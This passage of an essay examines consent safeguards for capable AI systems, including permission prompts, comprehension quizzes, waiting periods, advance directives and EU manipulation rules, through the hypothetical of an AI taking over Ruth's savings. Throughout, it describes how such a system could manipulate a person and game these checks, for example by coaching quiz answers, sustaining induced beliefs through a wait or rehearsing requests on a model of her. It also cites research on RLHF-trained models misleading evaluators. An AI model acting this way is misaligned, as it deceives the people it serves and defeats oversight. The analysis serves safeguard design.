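Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, while an earlier figure was 93 percent. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Perhaps people pay more attention to a plan because they can see what it is for, but an agent's plans may also need correcting more often than its individual commands.

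A request that people should refuse can test whether they are paying attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

These testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, since none of their own work was at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. The drop over the session probably shows that repetition wears people down, but the testers who reached fifty prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly.

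Even so, on these figures, a user's approval appears to be very weak evidence that a request is safe. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 97 percent of harmless requests and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones. Approval would then lower the chance that a request is dangerous only from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent.

Software professionals describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 of them about permission prompts, allowing more than one answer. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee who checked each request called it exhausting.

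Reading a request carefully doesn't help much if the request leaves out the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents, points out that prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes anything the script contains, so the user may understand every word of an accurate prompt without knowing what they have permitted.

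In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) removed this difficulty by describing each action in plain language. In the study, 113 people with no software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an AI reviewer that let routine actions through and passed the rest to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

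| How permission worked | Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions | Unrequested actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 40% | 40% |
| AI reviewer passes doubtful actions to the user | 46% | 46% |
| User sets rules in advance | 67% | 60% |

People who wrote their own rules let the most through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time, and they usually said yes. Part of the 67 percent is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it. But the gap remains in the last column, which includes those automatic refusals. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were also not fully comparable, since Yan recruited some extra people only for the third group.

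Asking users less often didn't help here, though it is an obvious remedy for fatigue. The second group saw ten prompts, compared with eighteen for the first, but approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. The simulation lasted eleven minutes, which may be too short for anyone to get tired.

Users aren't always making a mistake when they approve an action they didn't request. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it did. But Yan found that people in all three groups felt firmly in control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed which system let more unrequested actions through.

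Anthropic responded to high approval rates by asking users for permission less often. In March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automated check that makes permission decisions for the user. The check became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Many users had already chosen to approve everything automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code did so in about 20 percent of their sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

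If people rarely notice a dangerous command, an automated check may well protect their files better than they do. But they give up some control, because an AI system now makes the final decision on most individual steps. That's a reasonable trade for someone who is editing software and can change the setting. It would be an odd way to reform a consent requirement meant to stop AI systems from making decisions for people.

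Salerno and colleagues would keep the prompts and improve them. They want agents to make important actions easier to review and to show whether an action can be undone. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. For an AI system that keeps a model of Ruth, this would mean not counting a hundred approvals she clicked through when tired as evidence that she likes being managed.

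### Checking whether people understood

Medicine and medical research have gone further than websites by asking people what they understood, with mediocre results. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies. About 76 percent of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, but only about 52 percent understood that chance would decide which treatment they received. Understanding had not improved over the three decades.

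*Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) reviews trials of different methods. The table shows how many trials of each method found a statistically significant improvement in understanding.

| Method | Trials | Trials with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Video or other multimedia | 12 | 3 |
| Clearer or shorter forms | 15 | 6 |
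| Longer discussion with a person | 5 | 3 |
| Test followed by feedback | 5 | 5 |

Testing people and then correcting their mistakes appears to work best, but Flory and Emanuel warn that these trials may have measured memorization rather than understanding, because people do better on questions they have already practised. They were more hopeful about longer discussions, where the two trials that didn't reach significance came close.

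In *teach-back*, another common method, the doctor asks patients to explain the procedure in their own words and corrects what they get wrong. This should be harder to pass by memorizing, but the gain in comprehension can be small. Fink, Prochazka and colleagues tested a version of it in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), with 575 patients facing one of four operations. Average comprehension was about 71 percent with it and 68 percent without it.

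Language models could make good explanations much cheaper. An early study, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker, Trang and colleagues, 2023), compared surgeons' accounts of the risks and benefits of six operations with a chatbot's. The chatbot's were easier to read, and the researchers scored them as more complete and accurate. But they scored only the documents, so the result doesn't show that patients would have understood more. A model can also answer questions for as long as the patient likes, which may matter more than readability, given how well longer discussions worked.

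Higher comprehension scores do not necessarily mean better decisions. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, people need to understand a proposal in order to authorize it, so someone who fully understands a risky operation can validly consent to it even if the decision is unwise. A comprehension check could therefore succeed even if it never changed anyone's answer.

But a score may also fail to measure the understanding that authorization requires. A research participant can correctly answer that chance will decide their treatment and still expect their doctor to pick whatever suits them best. Bioethicists call this the *therapeutic misconception*. Scores also tend to give every fact equal weight. If Ruth gets nine out of ten questions right but doesn't realise that taking back control of her savings would be very difficult, she may have missed the one fact that would have made her refuse.

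### Teaching to the quiz

Suppose there are twenty relevant facts about the arrangement with Ruth's savings, and a quiz covers five of them. If the system knows which five, it can go over them until she has memorized them and mention the other fifteen once, quickly. She can then get a perfect score after learning only a quarter of the relevant facts, without the system having lied to her.

A simple improvement is for someone else to draw the five questions at random after the system has finished explaining. If Ruth has learned ten of the twenty facts, her chance of a perfect score falls to 1.6 percent, and even with fifteen it is only 19 percent. The system has to teach her almost everything before she is likely to pass. This quiz becomes easier to pass as she understands more, unlike one that is merely difficult. Predicting her answers is of little use to the system unless it can also predict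 the questions.

But whoever writes the list of twenty facts may leave something out. If they didn't think of free bill reminders, Ruth could learn the whole list without considering the option she would have liked best. A quiz also doesn't test how much weight she gives each fact. In the earlier example, where Ruth learned four facts in different orders, she would have got full marks every time, whether she agreed or refused.

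A system could also learn to help people pass a comprehension check without understanding the material, even if no one intended it to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report a version of this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a standard method of training models to win human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and the computer programs they wrote. After training, the models were correct no more often, but people were more likely to accept their wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators ran.

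Those models are old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. Still, someone with ten minutes to judge a long, technical answer is in much the same position as a patient with a consent form. The more recent experiments with simulated users and with o3, described above, suggest that the problem persists.

A developer might reward an AI system for its users' quiz scores, hoping to encourage clear explanations. But training would favour whatever raised the scores, and coaching users on the expected answers is quicker than explaining a complicated arrangement. The developer could avoid this by using the quiz only to check the system, not to train it. But if the developer then kept revising the system until scores were high enough, the quiz would still gradually shape it.

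### Consequences nobody can describe

All these procedures assume that someone can state what the person is agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that this is often false for generative AI. People can agree to let a company train a model on their data, but neither they nor the company can foresee everything the model will later produce. One of their examples is an actor who records her voice for audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could then use her voice to give financial advice or endorse a politician. They add that she can't fully withdraw her consent, because removing the influence of her recordings from a trained model is very hard.

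The audiobook case is less of a problem for consent than it seems. The actor agreed to audiobooks, so a political endorsement falls outside her permission, and whoever produces it acts without her consent. She can forbid all other uses without foreseeing each misuse. Her difficulty is getting people to respect that limit.

Inferences are harder to exclude, because people don't know what their data reveals. Pistilli and Trevelin recall how the American retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A customer who agreed to let the shop record her purchases could understand exactly what it would record without realizing that it could infer her pregnancy. She could refuse any use of the data beyond, say, handling returns, but she would first have to suspect that some other use was worth refusing.

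A proposal to alter Ruth's character would be harder still. If Sobel is right that some features of a life can be learned only by living it, she could not learn from any disclosure what the change would be like, and no quiz could test whether she knew. She could still understand that nobody knows what it would be like, and agree to take the risk. Patients who join the first trial of a new drug do something similar, and few people think their consent is worthless. But their doctors share most of their ignorance and can usually tell them what sort of harm to expect.

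A system that can predict Ruth very well may not share her uncertainty about how the intervention will change her. It might expect particular changes in what she will care about but be unable to explain them in terms she can follow. "Nobody knows how this will change you" would then be false, though she couldn't find that out. An honest system would have to tell her that it has a good idea of what will happen but can't make her understand it, which would be a sensible reason for her to refuse.

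## Waiting periods, advance consent and later approval

A quiz or a consent screen records Ruth's answer at one moment, but a rule can also take account of what she wants at other times. A *waiting period* requires a delay between a request or first agreement and the action, so that she can still refuse. A right of withdrawal lets her end the arrangement after it has begun. With advance consent, she decides now about a time when she may be unable to decide well. *Subsequent approval* is approval she gives after the intervention. Each adds an answer that could protect her, and that the asker could try to influence.

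### Time to cool down

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes *waiting periods* as separating a choice from the action that follows it, which gives people time to back out of a spontaneous decision. The usual theory is that strong feelings distort choices but soon pass. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) applies this to people who want a gun because they are furious or suicidal, and who may feel differently by the time they can collect it. A delay also gives people time to ask someone else. If Ruth agreed to hand over her savings on the evening the frightening letter came from her bank, she could still phone her sister the next day.

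Gun laws of this kind postpone delivery, while consumer laws more often let a sale go through and give the buyer a few days to cancel it. Buyers hardly ever do. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports on calls to 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, of which 200 answered questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35 percent said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent did.

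Low use doesn't prove the right is worthless. Most buyers may have been happy with what they bought, and businesses willing to answer a law professor's questions may be more scrupulous than average. Sovern also said in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers might be offering better deals because buyers can back out.

But he suspects that buyers' psychology makes them less likely to use the right to cancel. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a candy bar, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. Someone who has just signed a contract may likewise already think of the purchase as hers and avoid evidence that she made a mistake. It also matters whether buyers know about the right. Of the sellers who never mentioned it aloud, 53 percent said nobody cancelled, compared with 27 percent of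 those who did mention it. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

A right to cancel can help the seller. Almost a third of the sellers who answered thought it made people more willing to buy. One of the five true facts in the system's script for Ruth was that she could cancel whenever she wanted, and the system may have included it for this reason.

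An obvious improvement is to require a second yes after the delay, so that the agreement lapses if Ruth does nothing. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, found that consumers offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30 percent of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. An opt-in rule therefore protects people who do nothing, but it also gives the seller a reason to contact them again, because it would otherwise lose those sales.

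### Evidence from gun purchases

Studies of American gun laws provide better evidence that a short delay can change what people do. Luca and colleagues compared states that introduced waiting periods, typically of two to seven days, with states that didn't. They also examined a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states in 1994.

Later researchers have focused on suicide. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises work by Arnold and Priestley, and UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* describes a study led by Griffin Edwards.

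| Study | Gun suicides | Gun homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, changes in state law, 1970–2014 | 7–11% lower | 17% lower |
| Luca and colleagues, federal wait from 1994 | 6% lower | 17% lower |
| Edwards and colleagues, reported by UAB and Hadah and colleagues | 2–7% lower | No reduction |
| Arnold and Priestley, reported by ICPSR | 5% lower | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | 12% lower | – |

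Waits reduced gun suicides in all the studies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Luca and colleagues' result for suicide didn't hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Hadah and colleagues found that after states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5 percent but other suicides rose by 12.6 percent. A gun law can't easily explain the rise in other suicides, so something else was probably changing in those states. Their estimates for particular groups are also hard to reconcile with the total, since they report a fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people, who are most of the population, but only 0.92 overall.

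Even so, a RAND Corporation review reached a similar conclusion. It counts waiting periods among the few gun laws that consistently show measurable effects, according to We Are The Mighty's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, presumably because people nearer the border could drive across it. A waiting period for AI systems would have a similar weakness if Ruth could get the same service immediately from a provider in another country.

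### Why a belief outlasts the wait

A gun dealer usually doesn't know why a customer is angry and can't keep him angry for a week. An AI system that talks to Ruth every day is much better placed to keep her in the state of mind that led her to agree.

Suppose Ruth's attitude to the arrangement can be scored, and she agrees whenever the score is above zero. Her score is normally −10, but the letter from the bank frightens her, which adds 15 points and raises it to +5. If half of the fear wears off each day, her score falls to −2.5 the next day, so a one-day waiting period is enough for her to refuse.

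Suppose the system has instead convinced Ruth that she is losing the ability to manage her money, and this belief also adds 15 points. If the belief loses 3 percent of its strength each day, about 40 percent of it is left after a month, which is roughly the persistence researchers measured for GPT-4o. Ruth would still say yes after 13 days, so a one-week wait would not protect her and a two-week wait would only just do so. The system could also keep the belief from fading by adding 0.45 points a day, perhaps with an occasional kind remark about a bill she had forgotten.

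A change in Ruth's circumstances may not fade during the wait. The bank website will be just as baffling in a month. If the system keeps paying her bills during the wait, she will be even more out of practice when it ends. If it stops, she may miss the help and agree in order to get it back. Forbidding all contact during the wait would have the same problem, because she would also lose the system's help with many other things.

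The system could also start the waiting period early. It might ask Ruth on a calm Sunday to sign a provisional request, "just in case", which commits her to nothing. When the frightening letter arrives two months later, the waiting period has already run out, so she can confirm the request that same evening, on the very impulse the delay was supposed to outlast. To prevent this, a rule could make provisional requests expire quickly, or measure the delay from the last time the asker raised the subject.

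Consulting other people is a better protection if they have information the system can't control. Ruth's sister, for example, might mention free bill reminders. But if the sister uses the same system, it could use the week before the call to influence what she tells Ruth.

### People who have already decided

Delays also affect people who have already decided. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that buyers rarely use the right to cancel when a long time passes between starting a transaction and signing the contract. Those buyers have presumably done most of their thinking before the cooling-off period begins.

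In medicine, a delay can do serious harm. *The impact of mandatory waiting periods on abortion-related outcomes*, which reviews American evidence and is critical of such rules, reports that women usually decide quickly and with high certainty, which a mandatory wait doesn't significantly increase. The waits cause delay and expense, especially for women who are poor or live far from a clinic. In *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access*, a woman who was pregnant after a rape describes how Utah's 72-hour wait would have meant waiting a couple more weeks because the clinic had no earlier appointments. She went to Nevada instead.

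A waiting period can help a few people even if it doesn't help most. *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland* reports interviews with family doctors about a compulsory three-day wait before an abortion. All but one wanted to remove the wait or make it optional, but several thought it was useful for some patients. An optional wait would help patients who knew they were unsure, but not those who felt certain only because of pressure.

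The United States requires a 30-day wait before sterilization for women insured through Medicaid, its public programme for people on low incomes. The government introduced the rule in the 1970s, after doctors had sterilized poor women without valid consent. The rule now often prevents women from having an operation they want. As *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* explains, a woman who wants to be sterilized before she leaves hospital after giving birth must have signed the consent form at least 30 days earlier. According to *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, between 30 and 50 percent of all patients who want sterilization then go home without it. Several studies found that the most common reason was the lack of a valid Medicaid form.

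If 98 of every 100 people would give the same answer after a wait, the rule delays 98 people to protect two. This may be justified for Ruth's savings, since a month's delay might cost her one late fee and a mistake could cost her nearly everything. It is much harder to justify for someone in pain, and an AI system that offered to cure a painful disease could fairly object to the rule.

### When withdrawal stops working

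A right to withdraw makes a mistake temporary only if Ruth can still undo the arrangement and still wants to. After two years without handling money, she may be unable to manage her accounts even if the system returns them as soon as she asks.

It is harder to notice when a person loses the wish to withdraw. Suppose the system offers to make Ruth less anxious about depending on others. She agrees, on condition that it asks her every month whether she wants her old character back. If the change works, she will say no every month, and after a year the system will have recorded twelve confirmations.

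Those twelve answers may be no better evidence than one. Suppose 60 percent of the people who accept this change are better off by the standards they held before it, and 40 percent are worse off. If 99 percent of each group decline to reverse it, then knowing that Ruth declined doesn't change the chance that she is better off, which is still 60 percent. Asking her more often doesn't help, because the change itself leads people in both groups to decline.

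This doesn't mean people should distrust every change they are later glad of. Someone who recovers from depression also has different wishes afterwards, and few people would doubt her when she says she doesn't want the illness back. But her friends don't have to rely on her refusal to reverse the treatment, because they have other evidence that she is better. For example, she can now do things that she said she wanted when she was ill.

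The remedy for unused rights to cancel may also help here. If the change wore off after a month, Ruth would have to ask for it again, with roughly her old motives. Some changes can't wear off, though, and even a temporary one would leave her with new memories and habits.

### Which self decides

A *Ulysses contract* is a person's advance instruction to ignore her later objections. It most often comes from someone with a recurring mental illness who wants doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she refuses. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, which usually covers a time when the patient can't express a decision at all, it covers a time when she is expected to say no. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

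The earlier self has a strong claim in such cases. A patient with bipolar disorder who has been through several manic episodes may know exactly what she will say in the next one and how she will feel about it afterwards. If her doctors obey a refusal she makes while manic, they are arguably letting the illness override her own wishes.

Ronald Dworkin defended a more controversial use of the earlier self's authority in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems remarkably happy, and supposes that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He argues that doctors should respect it because she signed it when she could still judge what sort of life she wanted as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the present Margo has interests of her own, and that people cannot easily foresee what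 life with dementia will be like for them.

General rules for choosing between the selves quickly run into trouble. The philosopher Eric Chwang considers several in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009). One is to follow the person's last answer before the intervention, but this fails if they said no while sober and then yes while drunk. Joel Feinberg proposed following the most voluntary decision, and perhaps the earlier one in a tie. Gerald Dworkin suggested that consent should stand if it explicitly rules out later refusal. But Chwang doubts that this would permit anyone to kill a mildly senile man who now wants to live, even if the man had foreseen exactly this situation when he consented. Chwang also imagines a creature that loves its red hat but, in its only five minutes of lucidity, forbids anyone to let it wear the hat again, and he doesn't know whether to obey.

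An AI system could exploit any of these rules if it could influence both selves, as the table shows.

| Whose answer the rule follows | How a system could meet the rule in letter only |
|---|---|
| The earlier self's | Get Ruth to sign away her right to object, then ignore her objections |
| The later self's | Intervene first, in a way that leaves her content |
| The most voluntary self's | Find evidence that she was tired or upset whenever she objected |
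| Both selves' | Find words that win the first yes for a change that produces the second |

The last rule is the hardest to get around, because the system has to persuade Ruth before altering her. Canadian law on assisted dying contains a version of it. As *Health care providers' ethical perspectives on waiver of final consent* explains, the 2016 law required a ten-day wait after a written request and then a second consent immediately before death. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients' loss of decision-making capacity* believed that the wait made patients more likely to lose the capacity to decide, and with it their eligibility. In *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7*, the biggest concern was that patients were choosing to die too early because they feared becoming ineligible in this way.

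In 2021, Canada's Parliament dropped the ten-day wait for medical assistance in dying for patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. Nearly all the practitioners in *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law* welcomed this, although one thought the wait had given families time to come to terms with the decision. Parliament also let patients at risk of losing capacity waive the final consent in advance, but a doctor still can't go ahead if the patient refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures.

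Applying that principle everywhere would abolish Ulysses contracts. A narrower rule could allow them only where the person has already been in the state the contract covers, asked for the contract on her own initiative, and made it with someone who gains nothing from enforcing it. Many psychiatric patients could meet these conditions. Ruth couldn't meet them for a change to her character, because she has never lived with the altered character and the system proposed the change.

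### Approval after the fact

If later wishes count at all, an intervener might act first and hope for approval afterwards, as parents often do. In a 1972 article, Gerald Dworkin called parents' paternalism a "wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restriction was wise.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed this into a general account. She calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone coercively, mainly for that person's own welfare. Such acts seem to violate a right not to be interfered with, but people can give up their rights by consenting. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes Carter on how this can happen. The person may explicitly consent before or after the act. It is also enough if she is afterwards disposed to consent when asked or given relevant information.

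The account fits the walker at the unsafe bridge, who will probably thank the bystander as soon as he hears about the danger. Critics objected that consent can't work backwards. Van De Veer later called it "surpassingly mysterious" how a person could give up a right after someone had violated it. He also pointed out that the person might die before approving, so the morality of the act would depend on luck.

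Chwang defends later consent by arguing that earlier consent has the same problems. He separates consent from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, the owner may be glad it happened and still demand compensation. On Chwang's view, to consent is to *not mind*, meaning to give up any claim to compensation, and a person can do that before or after the event. As for luck, he says that if a reasonable expectation of consent is enough for a surgeon whose records are wrong, it should also be enough for someone who expects approval later.

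This makes subsequent consent coherent, but such consent may not amount to permission. A creditor who forgives a debt gives up her claim, but the money was owed until then. Ruth could likewise give up her claim against the system for taking over her savings, even though it had no right to do so. Chwang wonders whether "forgiveness" is the right word for the attitude he describes, and forgiveness normally presupposes a wrong.

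His reply about luck is also dangerous when the intervener is very capable. If a reasonable expectation of approval is enough, a system that can predict that Ruth will approve doesn't have to wait until she does. If the system can also make her approve, it can always meet this standard.

### When the intervention produces the approval

Carter's article includes an example of brainwashing that became a standard objection to her view. If a mad scientist can make people approve of whatever he has done to them, their approval can't justify it. Chwang replies that brainwashing also invalidates consent given beforehand. If brainwashing changed someone's mind, he thinks her earlier opinion should count for more. Children raised in a cult had no earlier opinion, so he also requires that approval come about in the right way, without bypassing the person's reason. He leaves it to others to say which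 ways are right, and philosophers who try to define manipulation have the same problem.

Chwang is correct that both kinds of consent can be corrupted. But an asker who needs consent beforehand has to get it from the person as she is, mostly by talking to her or changing her surroundings. An asker who needs only later approval can also use the intervention itself to produce that approval. Disapproval afterwards may also come too late to undo an action that a refusal beforehand would have prevented.

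Another approach gives later disapproval more weight than later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that interfering with someone whose judgment is seriously impaired doesn't need later approval to be justified. If the walker later condemns the bystander, the interference was still right, but any further interference would be wrong. A system bound by this rule could act in an emergency but would have to stop when Ruth objected. The rule does little to prevent interventions that remove her wish to object.

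Ronald Dworkin and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka both hold that a life doesn't go better because of something the person living it sees no value in. Kymlicka gives the example of an unbeliever whom the state forces to pray. Praying doesn't improve his life, because he thinks it is pointless. He might come to believe later, but Dworkin argues that later endorsement doesn't count if the means of securing it made the person less able to reflect on whether the change was good. For similar reasons, Kymlicka insists that people must be free to question their beliefs about what is worth doing.

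Their condition would rule out a treatment that made Ruth unable to imagine managing alone. It wouldn't clearly rule out one that changed only what she enjoys, because she could still reflect as well as before, though starting from different tastes. Even if her endorsement were genuine, it would show only that her life was going well, not that the system had been entitled to change it.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why honest reflection may not settle the matter either. Paul asks the reader to imagine a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. Some real experiences, such as having a first child, may be similar, because they teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about most. Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual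 way, by estimating how much they would like each outcome, but that they can still choose to find out who they would become.

The vampires' approval is sincere and could arise without manipulation. But people who stay human may be just as glad that they did. If Ruth would approve of whichever life she ended up with, her approval can't show which was better for her. The system could get her approval by choosing either life, so requiring it afterward would not limit what the system could choose.

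### Motives that protect themselves

An honest mistake could make such a change permanent because, as Bostrom and Shulman warn, new motives can make a person resist reversing it. For example, a person who made herself completely loyal to a political movement would probably see a proposal to restore her old doubts as an attack on the movement. Bostrom and Shulman note that employers, religious authorities and friends might pressure people to make changes like this. They also advise against making many permanent choices early on, especially any that might remove the will to reverse them.

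As a safeguard for digital minds, they suggest a veto by an earlier saved state, which avoids this problem. The saved state still has the old motives, so the change can't have corrupted its judgment. It can also see how the altered mind lives, which no one can do when consenting in advance.

The choice of saved state affects which changes pass. Suppose a saved state vetoes any change that would move the mind's values more than 10 points from its own, and somebody proposes ten changes of 9 points each in the same direction. If the most recent version judges each change, all ten pass and the mind ends up 90 points from where it started. If the original judges them all, it vetoes the second, which would bring the total to 18. But an original saved at fifteen might also veto most of what a person learns by forty.

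A saved state may also be easy to manipulate. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies of a mind would let attackers experiment to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. An asker with its own copy of the judge could test different reports of the change on it until one won approval. The judge would also see the new life only from outside, so if Paul is right, it might reject something good because it couldn't understand it.

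### Judges for people who can't be copied

Ruth has no equivalent of a saved state. A temporary change comes closest, because once it wears off, someone like the earlier Ruth can judge what happened. She would also remember experiencing the change, which a saved state wouldn't. But those memories might have shifted her preferences, and she might miss the calm enough to ask for it again, as people do with drugs.

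Ruth's sister and old friends could form a panel with the power to order a reversal. They know what she used to care about, and the change hasn't altered their motives. But they may also have other interests, such as an inheritance or a wish to have the old Ruth back. A simulation of the earlier Ruth could represent her more directly, but the best simulations so far get about a quarter of survey answers wrong. The system proposing the change would also probably have the most data for building one.

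Ruth could also leave a record of her wishes before the change. The record would stay the same, but someone would have to interpret it. If she wrote "I want to stay independent", she may have meant that she wanted to run her own affairs. The altered Ruth could sincerely say that she is more independent than ever, since she no longer has to think about bills. The system could agree and cite her other remarks in support. If she has made 200 comments about money over the years and only 5 percent favour handing it over, the system still has ten authentic quotations to use.

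The system could also influence the record before the change. If it helped Ruth write the statement, it could suggest phrases broad enough to fit almost any outcome. It would be safer for her to write it with someone else, include specific tests, and leave it with a person with the power to reverse the change if she fails them. She might write that the arrangement must end if, after six months, she can't pay a bill without help.

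Specific tests are harder to reinterpret, but the system can train Ruth to pass them. It could have her practise paying one electricity bill until she can do it perfectly, while she forgets how to do everything else. She might also fail a test for a good reason, perhaps because she has taken up singing again and no longer wants to spend time on bills. Someone then has to decide whether to enforce the old statement against her present wishes. The statement gives her little protection if the system can make an exception whenever it judges that she has grown, but allowing no exceptions would bind her to a statement she made when she knew very little about the life she has now.

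## Rules for the party that asks

A quiz, a waiting period and a record of earlier wishes all test Ruth, so a system that can predict or train her may be able to get her to pass. Other safeguards restrict the system that asks, or bring in someone else to help Ruth answer.

### Limits on persuasion

Besides stricter consent standards and guardian AIs, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society at first restrict the deployment of extreme persuasive abilities, until it has more refined defences. They also suggest that people might have to use special interfaces to deal with very persuasive systems, or with surroundings those systems have heavily altered. The mention of surroundings is relevant to Ruth, because a baffling bank website made her want help.

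A simple interface could cap the length and speed of an AI's messages. In the debating contest described earlier, an AI limited to a human's pace and message length lost its lead over the coached debaters, so a cap would probably make an AI less persuasive. It would also slow down an AI that is teaching someone.

A stricter interface could require the system to make its request on a standard form stating what it wants to do, what that would cost, how Ruth could end it and what she could do instead. A system with 1,000 scripts would then have very little choice of wording. But unusual proposals are hard to explain on a standard form, and the form would control only the request. The system could still persuade Ruth over a month of ordinary conversation, then send the form on the evening she was most likely to agree.

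A rule could also ban searching for the wording that will win consent. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI might conceivably violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, for example by building an accurate model of their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. On that view, Ruth could object to a system rehearsing requests on a model of her even if it never sent her a request. Somebody would have to look inside the computer to enforce the ban. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that private hardware in general could be audited by a digital inspector with full access, which would report whether it found a crime and then discard its memories of the inspection.

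The inspector would have trouble deciding what to report, because a system has to predict how Ruth will understand a sentence to explain anything to her, and that skill is hard to separate from predicting what will persuade her. Byrnes considers building an AI that is bad at manipulating people even if it tries, like a first-rate engineer who is socially clueless. He has some ideas about how to do this, but expects a sufficiently capable system to work out what it was missing.

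### Existing rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

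The ban can apply even if nobody planned the distortion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers widened the original proposal to include unintended effects, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban doesn't require a person to have meant to deceive. A company therefore couldn't excuse its system just by showing that it had learned manipulation from users' ratings.

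The requirement of significant harm greatly narrows the ban. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and regulators should consider factors such as its cumulative effects and whether it is reversible. A system that talked Ruth into an arrangement and then lost her savings would probably meet this requirement. If it managed her money well, she would have lost control of her affairs without any obvious financial harm. A regulator could argue that her growing dependence was psychological harm, but a consent requirement is supposed to protect her even if nobody can show she is worse off.

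The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper describes as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works. Ruth's system could add that explanation to its script and look for a version that still got a yes. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that persuasion is likely to be lawful if it also "facilitates free and informed consent" and complies with other laws. This is circular as a test of whether Ruth's consent was free, since that depends partly on whether the system manipulated her. Freshfields points out that the guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually define lawful persuasion differently.

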